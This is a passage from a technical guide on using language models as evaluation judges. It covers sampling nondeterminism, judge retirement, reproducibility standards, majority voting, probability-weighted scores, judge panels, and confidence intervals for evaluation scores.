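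Tamba then set the temperature to zero, which reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Even with top-k = 1 added, which forced the model to take the most probable token, one or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts. The experiment used 690 calls to models from two providers. Since all seven items were close to the boundary, the flip rate for ordinary items should be much lower. Tamba argues more generally that a safety evaluation that reports one run, without measuring how much the judge varies, can present noise as a property of the system.

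Setting the temperature explicitly used to be an easy solution to the first of these problems, but many of the strongest models no longer allow it. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7, later Opus models and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Even on earlier models, according to the guide, a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs".

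According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn off the newest Opus model's reasoning, so they can't get an immediate verdict from it. They can only adjust how much it reasons, through a setting called *effort*. The default effort is medium, whereas on Claude Opus 5 it was high. An evaluator who switches between these models without setting the effort therefore changes both the model and its effort level.

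OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". An evaluator can therefore still use GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at temperature zero, but only if they reply without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer the "none" setting.

Setting a seed is no longer a good alternative. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* explains how to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by keeping the seed and all other settings the same. But OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the technical reference for the same interface, marks the seed as deprecated and states that determinism is not guaranteed. It refers developers to the *system fingerprint*, a code in each reply that helps them notice changes to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, but a developer on its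 forum complains in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that Responses has no seed setting.

Evaluators can learn from an error message that a setting doesn't work, but they may get no error if they reach these models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the service silently ignores the temperature for Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenRouter gives a similar warning for Claude Opus 4.7. The request succeeds, so an evaluator could report a temperature of zero without knowing that the model had used its default.

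| Judge | What happens when a request sets temperature to zero |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's API returns an error |
| The same Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter | The request succeeds, but the setting has no effect |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Works only with reasoning turned off |
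| An open model in vLLM or SGLang | Works, and the evaluator can add batch-invariant kernels |

A judge can be considerably less consistent when the user cannot control its temperature. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had four OpenAI models grade the same homework from 23 machine-learning students five times. The two GPT-4.1 models ran at a low temperature, while the two GPT-5 models required a temperature of at least 1.

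| Judge | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest range for one student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15 of 23 | 1.0 point |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11 of 23 | 3.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 23 | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 23 | 6.5 points |

Hajizada and colleagues attribute the gap to temperature and conclude that models without a low-temperature option need extra stability checks and human review before anyone uses them for grading. Temperature is probably part of the explanation, but the GPT-5 models also reason before they answer, which can add noise. Requiring an identical total is also a strict standard, since one changed mark on one question is enough to fail it.

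That advice now applies to many of the best judges available. The protocol by Norman and colleagues specifies at least three runs at temperature zero, which is impossible with Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The sensible substitute is to run the judge several times with the evaluation's settings and report the disagreement between runs.

### Judges that change or disappear

Providers also eventually shut down hosted judges. OpenAI's reference page lists shutdown dates of March 2026 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and October 2026 for the June 2023 version. These were the dated versions of GPT-4 around the time of the MT-Bench study, so researchers can no longer rerun that study's main judge. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini have a shutdown date of December 11, 2026, about a month after Hajizada and colleagues published their results for both models. The page *Claude Opus 4.7* on AWS, Amazon's cloud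 service, lists a launch date of April 16, 2026 and guarantees availability for only one year. An evaluator who tracks a product for longer than that will eventually have to change judges.

Yang and colleagues studied how changing the judge affects the results when the answers stay the same. They used four datasets and tested Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, four successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7, and two models from other families. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and for the best judge on each dataset.

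| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A model almost 19 times as large was much better on LLMBar, somewhat better on Chatbot Arena and no better on the other two. Yang and colleagues also compared each model with the next in its series on the three datasets of paired answers. After correcting for 18 tests, they found a significant gain only in the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

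The tests don't show that swapping one MiniMax release for the next is harmless, because they compare accuracy, and two judges with the same accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each is right on 85% of comparisons but they make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 30%. Accuracy on paired answers also doesn't measure changes in severity, such as the 133-point drop in average essay scores when Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6.

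Studies sometimes change judges partway through. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers of 16 models and Claude Opus 4.8 graded those of four others. The prompt and parser stayed the same, but the sampling presumably changed, because the study reports a temperature of zero for Opus 4.6, a setting that Opus 4.8 doesn't accept. Independent judges regraded a sample of 100 answers and agreed with the original grades on 89% to 94% of them. The study concludes that its grades don't depend on the judge's version.

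This check can miss a difference in strictness between the two versions. If one is stricter, most of the remaining 6% to 11% of disagreements could go in the same direction, which would shift the scores of the models it graded by several points. A more direct test is to have both versions grade the same answers and compare the verdicts one by one. OpenAI keeps a model available between announcing its retirement and shutting it down, so an evaluator needs to run the comparison within that period.

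### Identical text, identical verdict, identical conclusion

Whether an evaluation is reproducible depends on what has to stay the same. The strictest standard requires a rerun to give the same reply, token for token. A weaker standard requires only the same verdict on every item. The weakest requires only the same conclusion, such as which of two systems is better or whether a product meets its target.

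Rane's experiment shows how much results can differ between these standards. The table gives the share of questions on which a rerun at temperature zero differed. The extracted answer is the final answer without the surrounding text.

| What changed | After a restart | With the requests in a different order | Either change, with batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0% |
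| The extracted answer | 3.0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Whether the answer was right | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0% |

Overall accuracy was about 86%, and reordering the requests moved it by only 0.22 percentage points, even though more than a quarter of the texts changed. Every ordering would have led to the same conclusion about how good the model is. The sycophancy judge tested by Bohacek and colleagues similarly gave noisy scores but a stable ranking.

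A judge can also change while its average stays stable. With ordinary kernels, storing the intermediate results as 8-bit numbers changed 3.4% of the outcomes, about twice as many as reordering the requests did. But compared with one of the original runs, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong, so accuracy barely moved. If a provider made such a change to a hosted judge, an evaluator who watched only the overall pass rate would probably miss it. An evaluator who compared verdicts item by item on a fixed set of outputs would be more likely to notice.

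The evaluator also has to know how much variation is normal. Rane restarted the same setup three times, and any two of the three runs differed on 25 to 62 questions. When Rane used the most similar pair as the baseline, an automatic check reported a fault in the third run, although the setup had not changed. Rane therefore recommends at least three baseline runs.

The right standard depends on the use. Identical text is mainly useful for tracing a software fault. Identical verdicts matter when a verdict decides whether the refund bot's draft goes to a customer. For a comparison of two systems over hundreds of outputs, an identical conclusion is enough. The next table lists what an evaluator should record for each standard. Each row also requires everything in the rows below it.

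| Standard | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identical text | The model's weights and numerical precision, the type and number of GPUs, the version and settings of the serving software, and the seed |
| Identical verdict | The full prompt and criterion, the order of any answers, the exact model name, the provider and any intermediary, the date, the temperature and effort that actually applied, the parser, and the rule for retries and unreadable replies |
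| Identical conclusion | The outputs judged, the human labels, every raw reply and verdict, the rerun disagreement, and the rule that turns verdicts into a decision |

The first row is not achievable with most hosted judges, because the provider controls the hardware and the batches. The second mostly requires good habits. Hajizada and colleagues' grading system, for example, stores the model, the time and a *hash* of the rubric with every graded question. The hash is a short code calculated from the rubric's text, and it changes if anyone edits that text.

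Researchers can easily neglect to save a judge's raw replies, which can't be recovered later. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better, and some pairs became more accurate by as much as 32 percentage points. The software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't parse a judge's first verdict, and it didn't save the replies. Yang and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from debate rather than from unreadable first verdicts, and they advise against attributing it to debate.

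A judge's saved replies remain useful after the model is retired. An evaluator can run a corrected parser over them, recalculate the scores or compare the old verdicts with new human labels. But the replies can't show how the retired judge would have marked a new output. Evaluating the next version of the product will therefore require a new judge, which the evaluator has to validate against human labels before comparing its scores with the old ones.

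## Repeated judging, voting and reading the verdict probabilities

An evaluator who can't stop a judge's verdicts from varying can call the judge several times and take the majority verdict.

### What a majority vote can do

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on an output with probability p, and an evaluator calls it K times, where K is odd. If the calls are independent, the majority is right with probability

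P(K) = Σ C(K, j) p^j (1 − p)^(K − j), with j running from (K + 1)/2 to K

Here j is the number of right verdicts, and C(K, j) is the number of ways to pick j calls out of K. With three calls and p = 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time.

| Chance that one call is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
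|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Voting makes the verdict more stable in every row, but more accurate only where the judge already tends to give the correct verdict.

Most sets of outputs contain some that the judge usually gets right and some that it usually gets wrong. If a judge is right with probability 0.8 on each of 80 outputs and 0.4 on each of another 20, a single call per output gets 72 right on average. Taking the majority verdict of eleven calls per output raises the average to 84. With many more calls it falls back towards 80, because the majority verdict is eventually wrong on all 20 of the outputs with probability 0.4.

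The gain from voting is even smaller if the judge usually repeats its verdict. Yang and colleagues measured this with ρ, the correlation between the errors of repeated calls. It is 0 if the judge is equally likely to be right on every output, and 1 if it always repeats its verdict. One of two calls is right and the other wrong on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the outputs, where p is now the judge's average accuracy. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models. For Qwen3 1.7B, which had an accuracy of 46.3%, a ρ of 0.95 means that two calls differ on only about 2.5% of the outputs, so voting can correct very little.

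That judge's accuracy was 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five. Even this small gain may not be due to voting, since the single-call figure matches the one from the main experiment, which used a lower temperature.

To predict the accuracy of a vote, Yang and colleagues let the chance of a correct verdict vary between outputs according to a beta distribution, with its mean set by p and its spread by ρ. The median error of these predictions on LLMBar was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points when they assumed that errors in the verdicts were independent.

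### How many calls a stable verdict needs

In the experiment with 50 repeats per comparison, Yagubyan also calculated how often a smaller number of calls gives the same majority as all 50. One call did so 86.6% of the time, three calls about 90%, 11 calls 95% and 20 calls 97%.

This is much slower than the formula suggests. If every question had the average match rate of 86.6%, three calls would reach 95% and 11 would exceed 99%. The difference arises because the instability is concentrated in some of the questions. On the 14 questions with an average flip rate below 10%, three calls were enough for 95%. On the other 15, it took 15 calls to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. (Yagubyan presumably drew the calls with replacement, since otherwise a sample of 50 would simply be the reference.)

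The reference is the judge's own majority, so the curve measures reliability and not validity.

Yagubyan recommends at least ten calls per comparison, and up to 50 for decisions such as a model release. To reduce the number of calls, Yagubyan also suggests starting with five to ten and adding more only where the verdicts are split. That seems sensible, but if the split stays close to even, the extra calls mainly confirm that the judge has no clear preference, and reporting the split is then more informative than reporting a winner.

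### Reading the probability instead of sampling it

Estimating how likely a judge is to say "pass" by counting votes takes many calls. If the true probability is 0.7, the share of passes in 20 calls has a standard error of about 0.10. But a judge that answers in one token computes the probability on every call, and an evaluator can read it if the provider returns it. The probability is also less sensitive to rounding on the server than a greedy verdict, which flips if the probability moves from 0.501 to 0.499.

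For judges that give scores, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed weighting each possible score s_i by its probability:

score = Σ p(s_i) × s_i

G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. The weighting was meant to solve two problems. Judges tended to give most texts the same score, such as 3 out of 5, and they gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. On a set of news summaries, weighting raised GPT-3.5's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, and GPT-4's from 0.502 to 0.514. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them from 20 samples at temperature 1.

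Researchers still average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 paper on harmful behaviour that models pick up in training, uses this method to score how well responses align with human values on a scale from 0 to 100. In that paper, a judge that gives 60% of its probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40 produces a weighted score of 34. The average can hide a split between very different scores. A judge that gives 0 and 100 equal probability would produce a score of 50, which it might never give in practice.

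*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports the most thorough comparison of the distribution's mean with its mode, the single most probable verdict. It tested four judges on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human voters all agreed. The judges scored the answers separately, scored both in one prompt, or picked the better one. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, but these cases share judges and questions, so they are far from independent. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9.

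| Judge | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning | Mode, after reasoning | Mean, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking ties adds about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points of the 4-point gain. For Llama 3.1 8B, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points by the same calculation.

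Averaging a yes-or-no judge's verdicts by their probabilities should not make it more accurate than taking the most probable verdict. If "pass" counts as 1 and "fail" as 0, the mean is the probability of "pass", and rounding it gives the most probable verdict. An evaluator can still use the probability to rank outputs for human review, or to flag every refund answer with a probability of "fail" above 0.2, which catches more violations but raises more false alarms. The evaluator needs labelled outputs to choose the threshold, because a judge that gives "fail" a probability of 0.9 is not necessarily right 90% of the time.

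Probabilities also help with position bias. An evaluator can average the probabilities from both answer orders and then pick the winner, instead of recording a tie when the two orders give different winners. When Llama 3.1 8B chose between two answers and could declare a tie, combining the two distributions before picking the most probable verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

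*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that expected (mean) scores correlated better with human ratings than most probable scores did in most of the 30 combinations of model and dataset it tested. It compared five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each worked best at least once.

### Probabilities after reasoning

In the table, the mean is less accurate after reasoning for every judge. Across the two forms of scoring, Wang and colleagues found that the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning also narrowed the distributions. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation for GPT-4o's separate scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

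In the earlier example with three reasoning paths, the judge passes the answer 60% of the time overall, but once it has written a path, its probability of "pass" is either 0 or 1. The probability at the verdict token can therefore be close to 0 or 1 even when another run would give the opposite verdict. To estimate the overall 60%, the evaluator has to sample several reasoning paths and average their probabilities of "pass", which again requires repeated calls.

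Reasoning still helped some judges that had to pick a winner directly. Prometheus 2 7B was right on 75.4% of the MT-Bench pairs with reasoning and 33.4% without it. Wang and colleagues tested only short explanations by models from 2024, so their results don't show that today's reasoning models would judge better if they answered immediately.

The larger obstacle now is access, because many providers don't expose token probabilities and others return only some of them. The commercial interface used in *Auditing the Judge* returns the 20 most probable tokens. These usually include "pass" and "fail", but they can't cover all 101 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) met the same limit with Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave any missing score a probability of 0.00001. Because the replies were full of other digits, as in "Step 2", it also had to search for the word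 "Score:" to find the score. Where a provider returns no probabilities, an evaluator can estimate them from repeated calls, as Liu, Iter and colleagues did in 2023.

### Panels of different models

Repeated calls to one judge share its mistakes, so an alternative is to let different models vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 as judges of answers to factual questions. The table shows agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

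| Questions | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost about an eighth to a seventh as much. But Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on all three, and the panel performed almost the same as its best member. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725. The panel's clearer benefit was that it treated systems more evenly. On multi-step questions, the gap between the judge's score and the human score varied less from one system to another for the panel (a standard deviation of 2.2 points) than for any single judge (6.1 points for GPT-3.5).

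Larger panels have been less impressive. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, they chose the more plausible explanation of a story, and on the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better answer. For the first three datasets, the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli also simulated how nine judges with the same error rates would perform if their errors were independent.

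| Dataset | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentences) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentences) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The shortfall comes from judges making the same mistakes on the same items. Kohli summarises it with a formula from survey sampling:

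n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, φ is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of independent votes equivalent to the panel. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, about 2.6. The accuracy figures are consistent with this estimate. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and three independent judges with that accuracy would reach at least 75% by majority vote, more than the actual panel of nine did.

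Some of the shared errors may reflect debatable labels, since a label can rest on a narrow majority of the 100 people. But on items where at least 80 of the 100 agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by the same measure.

The next table compares the correlations for different kinds of panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. The last column is the limit 1/φ.

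| Voters | Correlation of errors | Most votes the panel can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| One judge called repeatedly (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66 to 0.97 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Judges from one family (Kohli, *SynthAVE*) | 0.44 and 0.53 | 2.3 and 1.9 |
| Judges from different families (Kohli, *SynthAVE*) | 0.39 and 0.34 | 2.6 and 2.9 |

The figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that a second model adds far more than a second call to the same model, and that a model from a different family usually adds somewhat more still. Family is only a rough guide to how similar two judges are. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

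Correlated errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy than they look. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Studies that treat near-unanimous verdicts as correct labels, such as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's, can therefore miss mistakes that the judges share.

Panels sometimes beat their best member. The *SynthAVE* panel did, although it was worth only about 2.6 votes. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites earlier work in which pooling three models improved agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best of them, measured by a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. Adding members doesn't always help. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) used models to label harmful posts about US elections. Votes among three models generally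 agreed better with people than single models did, especially when the models came from different families, but five models did slightly worse than three.

One likely reason for the mixed results is that an equal vote helps when the judges are about equally good and hurts when weak judges outvote a strong one. When Kohli removed one judge at a time from the panel, accuracy on MNLI rose in six of the nine cases. In *JudgeMoE*, giving six small judges equal weight gave an average rank correlation of 0.304 with human ratings, below the 0.341 of the best judge for each dataset. Weights learned from labelled examples raised the panel's correlation to 0.383, though its lead over the best judge was not statistically significant on those datasets.

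Finding the best judge also requires labels. Without them, an evaluator will usually do better with a panel than with a judge picked at random. On MNLI, the panel scored 72.0%, while single judges averaged 67.5%. With labels, an evaluator can check whether the best member alone does as well as the panel, but training a judge on them may be better. On *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of eight judges matched people's preferences on 47.9% of comparisons when the adverts were labelled and 50.4% when they weren't. A single Qwen3 8B judge trained on human preferences reached 50.5% and 55.8%.

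### Requiring every call to agree

A vote can use a rule other than majority. If a judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs, three independent calls can give very different results depending on the rule.

| When to flag an output | Violations caught | Acceptable outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One call fails it | 95% | 5% |
| All three calls fail it | 86% | 0.0125% |
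| At least two of three fail it | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Any of the three fails it | 99.99% | 14.3% |

The values in the second row are 0.95³ and 0.05³. This option suits a team with little time to review flags. A company that uses the judge to block bad refund answers before customers see them would do better with the last row, if it can tolerate the false alarms.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, adopted the all-must-fail rule because false alarms were overwhelming its analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as unearned praise or a mishandled safety disclosure. Over six months, the judges had flagged about 140,000 failures, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. The team let each judge run up to five times on the same output and stopped at the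 first pass, so most outputs needed about one call. The team also chose a new model for some judges and made most of the rubrics more lenient.

On 2,482 test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The extra correct flags must come from the new models and rubrics or from the checking, because the unanimity rule only removes flags. The checking differed because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the original flags but reviewed all 88 later ones by hand. The team also tuned the judges on these same cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.

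Repetition seems to have played a fairly small part in reducing flags. When Rohlfs and colleagues changed only the number of calls, from one to three, flags on three of the judges fell by about 40%. If the flags had been independent false alarms at a rate of 5%, they would have fallen by 99.75%, so most flags evidently recurred on every call. Five of the final judges run only once, including one for reading level, whose flag rate fell from 11.28% to zero. They believe the rubric changes were the main cause of the reduction.

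Those changes also altered what the judges measure. Under the old rubric for unearned praise, a response failed if it had three compliments in a short span. The new rubric requires at least five, and they must visibly crowd out the educational content. A response with four empty compliments may therefore pass now, even if the judge is no more accurate than before.

To check that the judges could still catch serious failures, the team wrote 570 obvious ones, between 12 and 79 for each judge. The final judges caught all of them. This is good evidence that the changes had not made any judge pass everything, but much weaker evidence of how reliably the judges catch failures in real use. The team required the judges for the most critical failures to catch every such case before deployment, so those judges could not have been selected without a perfect score. With only 12 cases, a perfect score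 is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

The test also leaves out the cases where requiring unanimity misses the most violations, because the team dropped any example that people considered borderline or on which people and models disagreed. If a judge fails an obvious violation 99% of the time, five independent calls will all fail it 95% of the time. For a subtler violation that the judge fails 70% of the time, the figure is only 17%.

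## From verdicts to a score with error bars

Most evaluations end in one number, such as the share of the refund bot's answers that pass. That number would be different if the evaluator had asked other questions, the bot had worded its answers differently or the judge had sampled other verdicts. An honest report therefore needs an interval around the number and a check that the judge's errors haven't shifted it.

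### Three sources of variation

Suppose an evaluator puts n questions (items) to the system, collects m outputs for each and calls the judge K times on each output. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average verdict is

Var = σ²_item / n + σ²_output / (nm) + σ²_judge / (nmK)

Here σ²_item measures how much the pass rate differs between items, σ²_output measures how much it differs between outputs for one item, and σ²_judge measures how much the verdict varies on one output. The square root of the total is the *standard error*, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

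An evaluator can estimate all three variances from a small pilot. Suppose 64% of verdicts are passes. The variance of a single verdict is then 0.64 × 0.36, or about 0.23. If two judge calls on the same output disagree 6% of the time, σ²_judge is half of that, or 0.03. If verdicts on two different outputs for the same item disagree 16% of the time, half of that, 0.08, is σ²_judge plus σ²_output, so σ²_output is 0.05. The remaining 0.15 of the total variance is σ²_item.

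With 200 items and one judge call per output, the standard error is √(0.23 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points. Making ten calls per output lowers it only to 3.2 points, because the extra calls reduce just the smallest of the three variance components. Using 800 items with one call per output lowers it to 1.7 points and takes fewer than half as many calls as making ten per output on 200 items.

Extra calls can also make a result look far more precise than it is. Ten calls on each of 200 outputs produce 2,000 verdicts, and treating these as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 3.2. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the repeats for each item and calculating the standard error from those averages. Treating related items as independent causes the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found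 a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, compared with 0.44 when the grouping was ignored.

The item term belongs in the formula only if the items represent a larger set of questions, as they usually do. If the evaluator cares only about these 200 questions, the term drops out and the standard error falls to 2.0 points.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to narrow the interval. Miller makes this argument about the model under test, but it also applies to a judge that answers in one token. If the judge's probabilities of "pass" are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single verdict has a variance of 1/4, and averaging repeated calls can reduce it toward 1/12. At temperature zero, every probability becomes 0 or 1, so the variance is still 1/4 but repeated calls can't reduce it. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, setting the temperature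 to zero also raises the pass rate from 67% to 75%.

Whether to collect more answers or make more judge calls depends on the system. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a fixed panel of three judges and found more variance from collecting new answers (0.25 to 0.45, depending on the model) than from rerunning the judges (at most 0.18). It recommends using any extra budget to collect more answers. By contrast, in the *CyclicJudge* experiment, new answers from some of the strong models added almost no variance.

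### The choice of judge

The formula assumes a fixed judge and prompt. If other judges would have been reasonable choices, differences in severity between judges add uncertainty that doesn't shrink as n grows. Zhu and colleagues measured this on MT-Bench with five judges. For GPT-5.2's answers, the judges' average scores had a variance of 0.34 around the panel average, while the other sources of uncertainty together contributed 0.016 with 80 questions and single calls.

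One suggestion is to have the judges take turns, so that each scores an equal share of the answers and their offsets cancel. With five judge calls per question in both cases, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of repetitions with a single judge and in 20% when the judges took turns. An error that all five judges share would remain, since the full panel is the standard of comparison.

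*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included choices such as the judge and the prompt. In simulations, ordinary 95% intervals became less likely to contain the true value as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a score that still depended on one judge and one prompt. On 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. The 44% is a rough estimate because it comes from only three judges. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judge calls.

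If an evaluator reports that 64% of answers respect the policy, the interval has to include the uncertainty from the choice of judge, unless human labels correct the judge's errors. The interval can leave that uncertainty out if the evaluator reports only that 64% passed according to this judge.

### Comparing two systems on the same items

When two systems answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one system's verdict from the other's on each question and compute the standard error of the differences. Hard questions tend to be hard for both systems, so much of the variance between questions cancels. The judge's noise remains because its verdict on each system is sampled separately.

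If both systems have the components above, and r is the correlation between their true pass rates across items, the variance of the difference is

Var = 2σ²_item(1 − r) / n + 2σ²_output / (nm) + 2σ²_judge / (nmK)

With r = 0.9, the item term falls from 0.30 to 0.03 before division by n. Judge noise then makes up 32% of the variance with single calls, compared with 13% for one system's score.

| Design | Judge calls per system | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the paired difference |
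|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one output, one call | 200 | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 200 items, one output, ten calls | 2,000 | 3.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 200 items, ten outputs, one call each | 2,000 | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 800 items, one output, one call | 800 | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

Without pairing, the standard error of the difference in the first row would be 4.8 points. Calling the judge ten times per output helps the comparison more than it helps a single score, but judging ten new outputs once each helps even more, because it averages over both kinds of noise.

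Real data show a similar pattern. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that noise from the models' answers was typically larger than noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 when Wang also averaged over repeated answers. HumanEval checks answers by running the code, so it has no judge noise, but a judge's noise would enter the comparison in the same way.

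### What a 14% flip rate does to a ranking

Yagubyan's figure of about 14 wrong outcomes per 100 comparisons overstates the risk to a ranking, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. Suppose the judge's usual verdict favours system A on 60 of 100 questions and system B on 40, and each verdict flips 14% of the time. On average, A loses 8.4 questions and gains 5.6, so its total falls from 60 to 57.2.

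The total number of wins also varies from run to run. If 18% of verdicts differ between reruns, as estimated earlier, the standard deviation is about 3 wins in 100. The next table shows how often the better system would get fewer than half the wins in a rerun on the same questions, assuming that verdicts flip independently and there are no ties.

| Better system's average share of wins | Reversals with 100 questions | Reversals with 1,000 questions |
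|---|---|---|
| 51% | 31% | 13% |
| 52% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 53% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 55% | 3% | under 0.1% |

The order of two systems is therefore much less likely to reverse than a single verdict, unless the systems are close. If one system's win rate is 55%, a new set of 100 questions would reverse the order about 13% of the time, so the choice of questions is more likely to affect the order than changes in the judge's verdicts are.

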